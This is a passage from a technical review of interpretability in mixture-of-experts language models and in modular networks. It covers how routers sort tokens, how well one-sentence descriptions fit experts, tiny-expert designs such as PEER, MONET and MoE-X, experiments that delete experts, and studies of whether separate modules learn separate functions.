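where ‖R‖ is the most that R can stretch any vector. Tokens with similar vectors must therefore have similar expert scores, as they confirmed in five models. The structure that the router sorts by already exists in the residual stream, and dense models have a residual stream too.

A comparison with a dense model should therefore sort the dense model's tokens as well. For example, researchers could divide them into 64 groups with k-means, train a probe on each group, and keep the best probe, as they would with 64 experts. If the dense neurons scored as well as the expert neurons, the experts' advantage would come from the sorting. If the expert neurons still scored higher, that would be better evidence that routing changes what neurons learn.

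The router's sorting still matters for interpreting the model, because an expert's neurons do nothing on tokens that go elsewhere. We can therefore describe those neurons using only the tokens they receive, whereas a dense neuron acts on every token. But using such a description also requires knowing when the router will choose that expert, so explaining the neuron partly involves explaining the router.

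inneratom-ai has not run the control on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Goodfire studied. In that model, the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, so the result could be different.

### One-sentence descriptions of experts

Herbst and colleagues also tried to describe whole experts. An expert can receive a token and still write almost nothing to the residual stream, so they ranked passages by the size of its contribution:

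gᵢ(x)·‖Eᵢ(x)‖

A language model was given 20 of the passages in which an expert contributed most, along with the tokens the expert promoted there, and wrote a one-sentence description of the expert. Another model instance used the description to separate ten more of the expert's passages from ten that belonged to other experts in the layer.

Most descriptions had an F1 above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B often exceeded 0.9. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the administrative geography of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks instead of broad subjects such as biology. They support this with a score that measures how much the words an expert promotes differ from the layer's average. In late layers, the score was much higher with the vocabulary divided into 5,000 groups than with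 10. Some of that difference is expected, because splitting broad groups into narrower ones can't lower a score of this kind.

They also used the descriptions to write new sentences. One sentence, for an expert that completes common expressions, was "We need to address the elephant in the room". The expert should respond at the second "the" and promote "room". They tested 30 OLMoE experts on 20 sentences each. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, it was unused about 80% of the time.

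That second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because OLMoE leaves any given expert unused on 87.5% of tokens on average. Only eight experts run on each token, so being among the top eight means little more than being chosen. The test shows that the descriptions help predict when the router will choose an expert. But the researchers estimated the experts' contributions instead of removing any experts, so the test doesn't show how the answer would change without one.

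The failures show how a description can be too narrow. One expert responded to ordinary verbs after words such as "can" or "to", but several of its strongest examples involved winning or overcoming something, so the description mentioned only "achievement and overcoming verbs". It picked out one of the ten passages it should have and no wrong ones, giving an F1 of 0.18.

### Experts that serve unrelated features

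A stricter test gave much lower scores. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) used the same method of describing experts but tested the descriptions on ordinary passages, 15 in which the router had chosen the expert and 85 in which it hadn't. The average F1 was 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 for OLMoE. In OLMoE, a list of the tokens most often sent to each expert did better, at 0.34, and 19% of the written descriptions scored zero.

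The scores from the two tests aren't directly comparable. Always answering yes gives an F1 of 0.67 on a test with ten matching and ten non-matching passages, but only 0.26 on one with 15 and 85. Lasy and colleagues also told the scoring model to be stricter about what counts as a match. The main difference, though, is that Herbst and colleagues tested the descriptions on the passages where an expert contributed most, while Lasy and colleagues tested them on the wider range of passages where the router chose it. A short description may fit the passages where an expert contributes most but miss most of what it does in the others.

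Lasy and colleagues argue that this everyday work is a collection of unrelated things. For each expert, they found the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They had a language model describe the features, then sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. If each expert specialised in one subject, its 20 features would all fall into one group. On average, they fell into 11.3 groups in one layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in one layer of OLMoE, while 20 features assigned at random would fall into about 16.6. An expert's features are therefore not arbitrary, but they cover far more than one subject. One expert, for example, handled herbs and spices as well as a type of instruction in C and C++.

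They give two reasons why training might produce such combinations. One is load balancing, which can scatter a subject over many experts. This effect depends on how much text the balancing rule averages over. OLMoE's full batches contain 4 million tokens and probably cover many subjects, so balancing over a full batch may not require scattering each one. The other reason comes from superposition theory, in which features that rarely occur together interfere little. Recipes and C programs seldom appear together, so one expert can handle both with little interference.

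This is consistent with the finding that neurons inside experts are readable. An OLMoE expert has 1,024 neurons, so some could respond only to spices and others only to C code, making each neuron monosemantic but not the expert as a whole. The toy result is also consistent with this, because Chaudhari and colleagues measured how features overlap inside an expert, not whether they have related meanings.

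Researchers disagree about whether one sentence can describe an expert. The answer may depend on whether we group features by meaning or by what the model does with them. An expert that closes brackets could do so in chemistry, law and computer code, so its features would fall into many groups by meaning even though it performs one operation. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens that need similar processing. Testing this would require comparing what an expert does to the residual stream in each of its roles.

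Their own method describes each expert using its 45 most predictive features instead of looking for a single job. For each feature, a language model is given examples where the router chose the expert and examples where it didn't, then combines the patterns into one description. This raised the average F1 to 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE. The descriptions are longer and still far from complete. For gpt-oss-20b, fewer than half of the passages they picked out were correct, and they missed about a third of those they should have found.

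Other researchers have found experts that respond mainly to particular languages, and small sets of experts whose removal changes whether a model refuses unsafe requests. Lasy and colleagues point out that such results show only that an expert takes part in a behaviour. Removing an expert because of its role in refusals may also damage unrelated abilities.

### Reading the route instead of the expert

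Ye and colleagues accept that single experts are polysemantic and look for meaning in the sequence of experts a token passes through. Two tokens that pass through the same polysemantic expert in one layer may go to different experts in the next. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, colons took different routes depending on whether they introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked a data type in Python.

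To study what drives these choices, they split each token's residual stream into a part the router can respond to and a part it can't. The router computes Rx, so it can respond only to directions in the span of R's rows. In gpt-oss-20b, the stream has 2,880 dimensions and each layer has 32 experts, so the router can respond to at most 32 of those dimensions. The rest of the stream can't affect which experts the router chooses in that layer, though the chosen experts still receive it.

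In the six models studied, the part visible to the router predicted the current layer's top expert about 99% of the time, but the next layer's only about 35% of the time. The invisible part predicted the next layer's top expert roughly 65% to 75% of the time. Each layer therefore seems to sort tokens by different information, which was invisible to earlier routers. The language of the text, the token's identity and its position were mostly in the invisible part, especially in the middle layers.

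Ye and colleagues then took about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text and grouped the tokens that had the same top expert in every layer from 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contained words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in different languages.

Tokens that match in nine layers in a row are bound to be somewhat similar. With 32 experts per layer, there are about 35 trillion possible routes of that length, so two tokens rarely share one unless their vectors are similar. To test whether the part of the stream visible to the router was special, the researchers used k-means to divide tokens into 32 groups in each layer and kept together those that shared a group in all nine. They did this separately for the visible part, the invisible part and the whole stream. In all three cases, an automated judge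 found at least 95% of the resulting groups interpretable.

Samples of ten tokens from a group contained an average of 4.3 different tokens when the groups came from the visible part, compared with 1.1 for the invisible part and 1.4 for the whole stream. The visible part grouped different words with similar roles, while the other two mostly grouped repetitions of one word. As with the neurons that inneratom-ai studied, sorting the tokens was enough to produce readable groups without using the router's decisions. Using the router's part of the stream made the groups more abstract.

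*Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) also reports routes that specialise without supervision, for example in punctuation, people's names or verbs such as "said". But there may be too many routes to describe. In a model with 24 layers and 16 experts per layer, the routes chosen by ordinary routing had an entropy of 22.2 bits over about 7 million tokens, equivalent to about 4.8 million equally common routes. Most tokens must therefore have taken a route that few others shared. Routes through fewer layers would be less numerous, but each would mix more meanings, and a route through a single layer is just a choice of expert.

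The experts a model uses may also change once it starts writing. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that prompts with different meanings could activate nearly the same experts while the model read them, but different experts while it wrote its answers. Descriptions based only on short prompts could therefore miss what experts do during long reasoning. Such descriptions also do not carry over easily between models. When two models answered the same mathematics question, their expert patterns overlapped by about 60%, no more than for entirely different questions.

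Ye and colleagues suggest that people could steer a model by changing only the part of the stream that the router takes as input. This would be a good test of whether routes explain behaviour. If one route handles colons in times of day, forcing a colon in a Python program onto it should change the model's prediction in a way we can specify in advance. But the chosen experts also take that part of the stream as input, so changing it could alter their calculations as well as the route.

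## Does splitting a layer into thousands of tiny experts make it legible?

The experts in the previous section are large. An OLMoE expert has 1,024 neurons, enough to handle several unrelated subjects. If experts are hard to summarise because they are big, designers could shrink them until each has room for only one meaning. The layer would then need a huge number of experts to stay capable. Several groups have built layers with hundreds of thousands of experts, or even a million, and in some of them each expert is a single neuron.

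### Choosing among a million experts

An ordinary router compares a token's vector with a separate list of weights for every expert. With 262,144 tiny experts, choosing among them this way would take far more computation than running the few chosen. Product keys, a technique Lample and colleagues introduced in 2019, make the choice with much less computation.

Imagine the experts in a grid with 512 rows and 512 columns. The router computes one score for each row and one for each column, and an expert's score is the sum of the two:

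score(i, j) = aᵢ + bⱼ

Two lists of 512 scores therefore address 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts, although the router has computed only 1,024 numbers.

The router doesn't have to add up every pair of row and column scores either. Suppose it has to find the 16 best experts. Each of them must be in one of the 16 best rows, because otherwise 16 better rows would each have a higher-scoring expert in the same column. The same is true of columns, so the router has to check only the 16 × 16 = 256 experts where the best rows and columns cross.

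He (2024), in *Mixture of A Million Experts*, used this method in a layer called PEER, which has a grid of 1,024 by 1,024, or about a million experts. Each expert is one neuron:

e(x) = σ(u·x)·v

Eight routing heads each select 16 single-neuron experts, so 128 neurons run on each token. In effect, PEER assembles a small feedforward layer for every token from a shared pool of neurons.

With the same training compute, a model with a PEER layer reached a perplexity of 16.45 on web text, compared with 18.31 for a dense model and 17.12 for one with 128 full-sized experts. The PEER layer replaced only the middle feedforward layer, so the rest of the model was still dense. Increasing the pool from about 16,000 experts to a million, while still running 128 of them, lowered perplexity from 23.47 to 20.64.

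*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a pool this large could easily leave many experts unused. In PEER, nearly all of the million experts were used, though some much more than others. PEER was designed for efficiency, and its paper includes no test of whether the experts had clear meanings.

The grid also limits what the router can express. For any two rows and two columns,

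score(1, 1) + score(2, 2) = score(1, 2) + score(2, 1)

If experts (1, 1) and (2, 2) both score 5, the scores of (1, 2) and (2, 1) add up to 10, so at least one of those scores 5 or more. A head therefore can't rank two experts from different rows and columns above both of the experts at the other corners, even if neither of those is relevant to the text. Extra heads help because each can choose a different expert, but the scores of a million experts still aren't all independent.

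### MONET builds experts from halves

A million experts also take up a lot of memory. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Monet* that a million single-neuron experts need about 4.3 billion weights in every layer when the residual stream has 2,048 numbers. Their own design, MONET, stores only 512 halves of one kind and 512 of another in each layer, and pairs them to make 262,144 experts.

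In the "horizontal" version, a bottom half detects things in the residual stream and a top half decides what to write. The expert in row i and column j is

Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ·σ(Uᵢ·x + bᵢ) + cⱼ

In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, each bottom half has 16 neurons, so all 512 together have 8,192, a normal number for a single feedforward layer of this width. MONET therefore has about as many neurons as an ordinary model, but more ways of connecting what they detect to what the layer writes. All 512 experts in the same row detect the same things and differ only in their outputs. In the "vertical" version, an expert takes half of its neurons from one list and half from the other.

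MONET multiplies the row and column weights instead of adding them. Suppose one head gives two rows weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and two columns weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The four experts where these rows and columns cross all run, with weights of 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12. The head can't run only two experts from opposite corners. To encourage specialisation, Park and colleagues added one penalty that pushes each head to put most of its weight on one row and one column, and another that encourages even use of the halves.

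MONET and ordinary dense Llama-style models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens and had similar total numbers of parameters. The table gives their average scores on eight benchmarks.

| Size of dense model / MONET | Dense | MONET, vertical | MONET, horizontal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million / 850 million | 0.463 | 0.453 | 0.446 |
| 1.3 billion / 1.4 billion | 0.484 | 0.478 | 0.463 |
| 3.8 billion / 4.1 billion | 0.520 | 0.511 | 0.503 |

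The loss in quality is small, especially for the vertical version. But MONET doesn't save computation the way most mixtures of experts do. Its training code runs every half on every token and then multiplies most of the results by zero, because sorting tokens among 262,144 experts would be impractical.

Some of the experts look very specific. One responds to the names of US states. Two others respond to the token "Bay", one in phrases such as "Bay Area" and the other in "Bayesian". But an expert labelled "Biology" responds to the token "tort" in tortoiseshell buttons, tortured souls and tortillas. Park and colleagues don't report what share of experts have a single clear meaning, and they acknowledge that they illustrate their automatic descriptions only with examples. Their main evidence comes from deleting experts.

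### Deleting a subject or a language

Park and colleagues assigned an expert to a subject if the router's weight for it was at least twice as high on that subject as on any other. They then deleted all the experts for one subject and tested the model on 14 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. "Deleting biology" meant removing 39,551 experts, about 2.5% of the total. (There are about 1.6 million in all, since the 24 layers share their routing choices in groups of four.)

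Accuracy on biology fell from 40.5% to 35.8%, while the average over the other subjects fell by 0.4 points. Deleting the chemistry experts lowered accuracy by 5.5 points in chemistry and 2.4 in biology, which is understandable because the subjects overlap. It is harder to explain why deleting the physics experts lowered accuracy by 1.2 points in physics but by 1.7 in chemistry and 1.6 in business.

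These models were weak to begin with, which makes the results hard to interpret. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The model scored 25.3% on mathematics before any deletion, so there was hardly any measurable knowledge to remove. Some of the tests are also small. The 4.1-point drop after deleting engineering amounts to six of 145 questions.

Deleting a subject's experts from MONET lowered the score on that subject by 2.7 points and on the others by 0.2, averaged over the 14 subjects. The same experiment lowered scores by 2.2 and 1.1 points when run on neurons in a dense model, and by 4.9 and 2.2 when run on experts in OLMoE. MONET was clearly more selective, but the deletions weren't equally large. About 6% of the dense model's neurons met the rule for a subject, compared with 2.2% of MONET's experts. No OLMoE expert met it, so Park and colleagues had to choose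 its experts by another rule.

The MONET paper also compared MONET with sparse autoencoder features in the language model Gemma 2, but that comparison mostly measured the effect of inserting the autoencoders. Inserting them lowered accuracy by about 3.9 points before any features were suppressed. Suppressing the biology features then barely changed accuracy on biology, which went from 49.1% to 49.3%.

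The results for programming languages are much stronger. Here the score is the percentage of problems where at least one of 100 attempts passes the tests.

| Deleted language | Score before | Score after | Largest loss in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 31.6 | 1.1 | Lua, 2.9 |
| C++ | 27.4 | 12.2 | Python, 3.5 |
| Java | 28.7 | 8.4 | Python, 5.3 |
| JavaScript | 30.4 | 21.3 | PHP, 3.1 |
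| Lua | 17.0 | 1.2 | PHP, 2.5 |
| PHP | 28.2 | 1.6 | Python, 3.0 |

Deleting the experts assigned to Python or PHP almost eliminated the model's ability to write that language, with only modest damage elsewhere. The same test hurt JavaScript least, even though it had by far the most experts assigned to it, about 175,000. Either the model's knowledge of JavaScript also lies in experts that serve several languages, or the rule for assigning experts picked many that don't matter much.

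With its Python experts removed, the model continued one Python function with a C-style main program and another with shell commands. It may have lost its knowledge of Python, its tendency to answer in Python, or both. Briefly training the damaged model on a little Python could help distinguish these possibilities, since knowledge that was only hidden should return quickly.

Deletion also reduced offensive language. On provocative prompts, removing the 4.1% of experts whose use correlated most with offensive text lowered the chance that at least one of 25 answers was offensive from 93% to 77%, without changing the average benchmark score. The correlations are weak, though, at about 0.35 even for experts the paper uses as examples. One of those experts responds to words such as "diseases" and "infections" in health advice, so deleting it could also remove medical knowledge.

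### A mixture of experts as one wide layer

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tried to make the neurons inside the experts more selective instead of making the experts smaller. Their model, MoE-X, has only eight experts per layer.

They start by rewriting a mixture of experts as a single wide layer. Expert j has activations zⱼ and an output matrix Wⱼ, and the router gives it a weight ωⱼ. The layer's output is

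Σⱼ ωⱼWⱼzⱼ = [W₁ W₂ … W₈]·[ω₁z₁; ω₂z₂; …; ω₈z₈]

On the right, all the output matrices are side by side and the weighted activations form one long list. With eight experts of 2,048 neurons each, the list has 16,384 entries. If the router picks two experts, the other six contribute 12,288 zeros. A mixture of experts is therefore equivalent to a wide layer in which blocks of neurons switch off together.

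The remaining 4,096 neurons can still all be active at once. In a version of the model that used the smooth activation function GELU, about 4,091 were nonzero on average. Replacing GELU with ReLU reduced this to about 166.

Yang and colleagues also changed the router so that it prefers experts with few active neurons. Running every expert to count them would defeat the purpose of routing, so the router estimates the number from the weights. For each input, it takes the mean and variance of the weights that an expert's neurons give to it. Treating the weights as normally distributed, it can calculate the mean μ and standard deviation s of what the neurons receive from the current token. An expert with D neurons should then have about

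D·Φ(μ/s)

active ones, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If μ is 0, this gives half of the 2,048 neurons. If μ equals −s, it gives only about 325, and the router prefers that expert. The estimates tracked the real numbers closely.

### What the chess test measures

To test whether the neurons were readable, Yang and colleagues trained eight-layer models on written records of chess games. The exact position on the board is known, so researchers can check whether a neuron corresponds to a fact about it. For each fact, the coverage score takes the F1 score of the neuron that best predicts it, then averages these scores across all the facts. The reconstruction score measures how well the whole board can be worked out from the neurons. All the models in the table had similar loss and the same number of active parameters.

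| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| PEER | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| MONET, horizontal | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| MONET, vertical | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Ordinary mixture of eight experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

PEER and both versions of MONET did worse than the ordinary dense model. Yang and colleagues suspect that product keys are the cause, because these keys tie the experts' scores together, but they didn't test this by giving the same tiny experts an ordinary router. The test also measures neurons scaled by their routing weights, while Park and colleagues claim that MONET's composite experts are the meaningful units. A neuron in one of MONET's bottom halves is part of 512 experts, so it could look confusing even if each of those experts had a clear role. Still, the result is some evidence against the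 idea that small experts will automatically be readable.

The success of the larger experts also calls for some caution, because MoE-X and the ordinary mixture had more chances of a high coverage score by luck. The score keeps only the best neuron for each fact, and they had 16,384 neurons to choose from, compared with 4,096 in the dense model.

Most of the improvement in reconstruction came from ReLU, which alone raised the ordinary mixture's score from 0.734 to 0.829. Adding the new router raised it by only another 0.011. Without ReLU, the new router barely changed reconstruction and lowered coverage. In the dense model, however, ReLU worsened both reconstruction and coverage. Limiting activity seems to have helped only when the layer also had spare capacity, as in the wide sparse models of Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina.

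Yang and colleagues then trained models on ordinary text. On one set of web pages, the smaller MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4 (lower is better), compared with 22.8 for a dense GPT-2-style model and 18.4 for an ordinary mixture of experts. The dense model used fewer parameters per token, 124 million against 180 million, so its higher perplexity doesn't show that a model can be made more readable without predicting text less well. When a language model described 1,000 neurons and used the descriptions to predict which passages activated them, the smaller MoE-X did about as well as sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2. A larger MoE-X did better, and neither version has an autoencoder's reconstruction errors.

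### Neurons without a threshold

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, went back to single-neuron experts and made them even simpler. The layer chooses eight neurons from a large pool in each of several parallel channels, using product keys. It then adds up their outputs with no activation function at all:

y = Σ gᵢ·(uᵢ·x)·vᵢ, over the chosen neurons

Here uᵢ is what neuron i responds to, vᵢ is what it writes, and gᵢ is its score from the router. In the largest models, fewer than 0.1% of the feedforward parameters are active for any given token.

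When Schug put the usual nonlinearity back into models with 1.2 billion parameters, perplexity rose from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1, depending on the nonlinear function. Choosing different neurons for different tokens apparently gives the layer all the nonlinearity it needs. With the same compute, the design was competitive with dense layers, ordinary mixtures of experts and PEER.

Schug's design gives the network more neurons but less freedom in what each one can compute. Once we know which neurons the router chose and their scores, each channel is a matrix of rank eight or less, so it can write along at most eight directions and we can analyse it with ordinary linear algebra. But the scores also depend on the token. Since gᵢ is a weighted sum of the inputs, a chosen neuron multiplies two weighted sums, as in the bilinear layers described earlier. As with larger experts, explaining the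 layer includes explaining the router.

To study legibility, Schug used a much smaller model, with four layers, trained on simple children's stories. Schug took each token's list of gate scores to represent the model's computation for that token, and compared tokens by the angle between their lists. In the third layer, the nearest neighbours of "dog" included "cat", "kitten", "bunny" and "mouse", and names formed a cluster near the pronouns. The nearest neighbours of "wore" were far away and had no obvious connection to it.

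Schug also tested whether the choice of neurons affects what the model says. Take two prompts such as "The turtle was" and another with a different animal, which should lead to different adjectives. The experiment runs the first prompt with gate scores from the second and measures how far the model's preference moves towards the second adjective:

effect = (m(swapped) − m(first)) / (m(second) − m(first))

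Here m is the difference between the scores of the two adjectives. An effect of 0 means the swap changed nothing, and 1 means the model fully switched its preference. The effects were only moderate, but they were larger when Schug swapped the scores at the noun than at the last word, which suggests that the model looks up the fact as soon as it reads the noun. Swapping all four layers had a much larger effect than swapping any single layer.

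These experiments assign meanings to combinations of neurons. They don't show that any single neuron has only one meaning. Each neuron is as simple as a neuron can be, but it could still take part in hundreds of unrelated combinations.

Tiny experts, like scattered weights, are awkward for current hardware. Schug matched the amount of computation but not the time it takes. To compare fairly with PEER, *MoRE* (2026) uses a specially written routine that avoids making a separate copy of the weights of the 448 neurons chosen for each token.

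### Replacing a layer after training

All these designs require training a new language model. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, instead replace a feedforward layer in an already trained model with a Mixture of Decoders. They train the replacement to reproduce the original layer's output while the rest of the model stays fixed.

The usual tool for this is a transcoder, a wide layer of neurons of which only a few are active at once. If 32 neurons are active, the output must be a combination of 32 fixed vectors, which is often too crude an imitation. A Mixture of Decoders makes each expert more powerful. It keeps a dense list of activations z like the original layer's, and gives each expert its own way of turning z into an output:

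y = Σ aₙ·(cₙ ⊙ Dz), over the chosen experts

All experts share the matrix D, and expert n multiplies each number in Dz by the matching entry in its own list cₙ. If no entry in cₙ is zero, the expert can write in as many directions as D can. For a layer of GPT-2 with 3,072 neurons and a residual stream of 768 numbers, 21,490 experts with separate output matrices would need about 51 billion weights, but sharing D reduces this to about 19 million. In the largest model tested, with 3 billion parameters, the layer has about 86,000 experts.

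In all four language models, the replacement preserved the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, regardless of how many units were active. But its experts were not clearly more readable than transcoder features. The two did about equally well on 34 tests of whether a single unit corresponded to a known concept. They also did about equally well when Oldfield and colleagues strengthened one unit at a time and asked two language models whether the resulting texts shared a theme.

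This is the opposite trade-off from Schug's. A decoder expert turns 768 numbers up or down rather than writing along one fixed vector, and those numbers depend on 3,072 dense activations. We might therefore know exactly when the expert is active and still have trouble saying what it adds. One expert also tended to be active on nearly all tokens and do a common basic calculation, while the others handled the differences.

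Like the cross-layer transcoders in the first section, the new layer could match the original layer's outputs through a different computation. This matters less if the new layer stays in the model permanently, because the model then uses the experts' computation instead of the original's.

### Can tiny experts still share meanings?

A 2026 status report on LessWrong, *Interpretable by Construction*, describes an attempt to extend PEER and MONET by grouping tiny experts into pools. A router first picks pools, then experts within them. Without any labels, the pools have come to specialise in areas such as code, biomedical text and academic citations.

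The author acknowledges that the project hasn't yet shown that individual experts have single meanings or that their functions explain the model's behaviour. Knowing what text an expert responds to isn't the same as knowing what it computes. The models so far have fewer than a billion parameters and trained for less than a day on one or two chips. The author wants to see the approach work with at least 8 billion parameters before trusting it at larger scales.

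A comment under the report raises a more basic problem, which is that a concept could be represented by a combination of experts. Suppose two experts are often active together. Expert A alone could mean "dog", expert B alone "cat", and both together "bird". Each would look fairly specific, but neither would represent "bird" by itself. Training rewards better predictions, so it would favor combinations if they let the network represent more concepts. Making the experts smaller doesn't prevent this, and the report's model can use up to 12 experts per layer on each token, which allows many combinations.

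The author plans to check whether pairs of experts are active together more often than chance would predict. This would find pairs that might carry a meaning jointly, but it wouldn't show that they do, because separate concepts also occur together. An expert for "red" and one for "ball" would often be active at the same time in children's stories even if each had only one meaning. A more informative test would be to remove expert A both in texts where expert B is active and in texts where it isn't. If A always means "dog", removing it should make the model less likely to talk about dogs in both cases. If A and B together mean "bird", the effect of removing A should depend on whether B is active.

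## Do networks with room for separate modules learn separate functions?

The expert designs in the last two sections divide a network into parts, and training determines what each part does. Experiments on smaller networks suggest that this often isn't enough for the parts to learn clearly separate functions. Training usually has to reward the separation or impose it, for example by limiting which data can change each part.

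A network is structurally modular if its units form groups with dense connections inside each group and few between groups. It is functionally modular if each group does one job and the network uses the same group whenever that job comes up.

Suppose a network has to add some pairs of numbers and multiply others. It could have two unconnected halves that each learn both operations, and output the average of their answers. Its structure would be as modular as possible, but neither half would specialize in one operation. In another network, one group of neurons is active only on additions and another only on multiplications. Every addition neuron has a strong negative connection to every multiplication neuron, which keeps the multiplication group switched off during additions. This network separates the two operations completely, but the groups are so densely connected that its weights don't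 look modular.

### How few connections does it take?

*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) tested how separate two groups of neurons must be before they specialise. The network had two groups of 100 neurons, and each group received a different handwritten digit. The network had to identify one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each group could specialise in its own digit, because it only had to send the other group information about whether that digit was odd or even.

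They varied p, the share of possible connections between the groups that the network could use, from a single connection in each direction to all 10,000. A standard score for structural modularity, Q, compares the connections inside groups with the number expected by chance. For this network, it is

Q = ½ · (1 − p)/(1 + p)

The score is 0 when the groups are fully connected and approaches 0.5 as the connections between them disappear.

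To measure specialisation, Béna and Goodman froze the trained network and retrained only the last step of each group's output. They then compared how accurately each group's output identified its own digit and the other group's. They used two other measures, one based on weight masks (described below) and one on correlations between activations.

With 18% of the possible connections between the groups present, Q was 0.35, but the groups showed little or no specialisation. On two of the three measures, specialisation began to rise only when fewer than 1% of these connections remained, or about 100 in each direction. On the third measure, which is based on masks, it rose substantially once the share fell to about 11%. The groups needed to exchange only one bit to do the task, but their functions became mixed through the spare connections during training.

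### Clusters in trained weights

Networks might also develop modules that nobody built in. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, searched for them using only the weights. They ignored the signs of the weights and used an algorithm called spectral clustering to divide the neurons into 12 groups, X₁ to X₁₂. They scored the result by its normalised cut:

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

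W is the total strength of the connections that leave a group, and vol is the sum of the total connection strength of each neuron in it. Each term is the share of a group's connection strength that leads outside, so a lower total means the groups are more separate. Simple image classifiers had n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4 before training, which means that on average about 86% of a group's connection strength led outside.

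Any uneven set of weights forms some clusters by chance, so Filan and colleagues compared the trained network with 50 copies whose weights had been shuffled within each layer. Training usually made networks more clusterable than they were at the start, but not always more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, helped make the simple classifiers more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Six larger classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs were all more clusterable than 99 of their 100 shuffled copies.

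The differences from chance can be reliable without being large. An earlier paper from the same group, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), found that every network trained on pictures of clothes was more modular than all 320 of its shuffled copies, while only one in ten of those trained on CIFAR-10 photographs was. The paper still described the trained networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

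Filan and colleagues also designed a task that should encourage modules. Each input showed two narrow images side by side, and the network had to add the numbers of their classes. It could process the images separately and combine the results at the end. Other networks were trained on pairs from the same class, where the answer was that class. When each network was compared with shuffled copies of itself, those trained on the addition task were more clusterable, but their absolute n-cuts were no lower. The separable task therefore had only a modest effect on the weights.

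Some of the clusters have a function. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, reports finding clusters that mattered to performance and whose neurons responded to consistent features, although not every cluster passed these tests. But making the weights more clusterable doesn't necessarily make the clusters more specialised. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, cite an experiment by Golechha and colleagues that rewarded networks for having non-interacting clusters. The circuits became smaller, but the clusters did not specialise more in particular tasks.

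### Learning to add twice

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for modules by starting from functions instead of clusters. They trained a network, froze its weights and then learned a mask that kept or removed each weight. They trained the mask to preserve performance on one function, with a penalty for each weight it was likely to keep. The remaining weights were the network's module for that function.

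In one test, a network learned to add or multiply two-digit numbers, giving only the last two digits of the answer. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped more near the input and output than in the hidden layers, which suggests that the network had partly separated the two operations.

The researchers also tested whether a network would reuse one adder for two sums. The network received four numbers and had to calculate a + b and c + d. In the feedforward version, the researchers presented one pair at a time, so a single adder could have handled both.

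| Weights kept | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Mask for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except the mask for a + b | 20% | 94% |

Guessing would be right 1% of the time. If the network had used one adder for both sums, removing the weights for a + b should have ruined c + d as well. Instead, it had learned addition twice, using mostly separate weights. Correcting a fault in one adder would leave the other unchanged.

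Spare capacity seems to encourage this duplication. Csordás and colleagues also trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled. The network could have learned a new first layer to undo each scrambling and reused its later layers, but it shared few weights between tasks until it ran out of unused ones. The later layers shared many more weights when the researchers strongly biased each new mask's starting values toward weights already in use.

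They suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the same weights have to move information to the right place and transform it. To use one adder for both sums, the network must bring each pair of numbers to the adder in the same form and then send each answer to the right output, so learning a second adder may be easier.

### Modules that go unused

If the difficulty is getting information to the right module, a network with a built-in way of choosing modules might do better. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested this on artificial tasks made up of known rules. In the simplest version, the input contains two numbers and a label c that says which rule to apply:

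y = α_c·x₁ + β_c·x₂

For example, rule 1 might add the numbers and rule 2 subtract the second from the first. The modular networks had exactly one module per rule, so a perfect division of labour was possible. Their output was the sum of the modules' answers, each multiplied by a weight pₘ. Mittal and colleagues compared four designs:

- a single network with no modules
- modules whose weights pₘ depend on the whole input
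- modules whose weights pₘ depend only on the rule label
- modules that the researchers assigned to the rules in advance

They trained about 20,000 models with 2 to 32 rules, including versions with attention and recurrent networks. The networks with assigned modules did best most often, especially when there were many rules. Networks that had to learn the assignment usually beat the single network, but often only slightly. Some modules went almost unused while others handled several rules, and this imbalance worsened with more rules. Showing the selector only the rule label helped but didn't produce a clean assignment.

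The networks with learned assignments could represent the perfect solution, but training didn't find it. Mittal and colleagues suggest load balancing as one possible remedy, but using the modules evenly doesn't ensure that they specialise. A network that chose modules at random would use them all equally, yet none would have its own function. The researchers used the same general training settings for every design instead of tuning each one, so better training might narrow the gap.

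### Making long connections expensive

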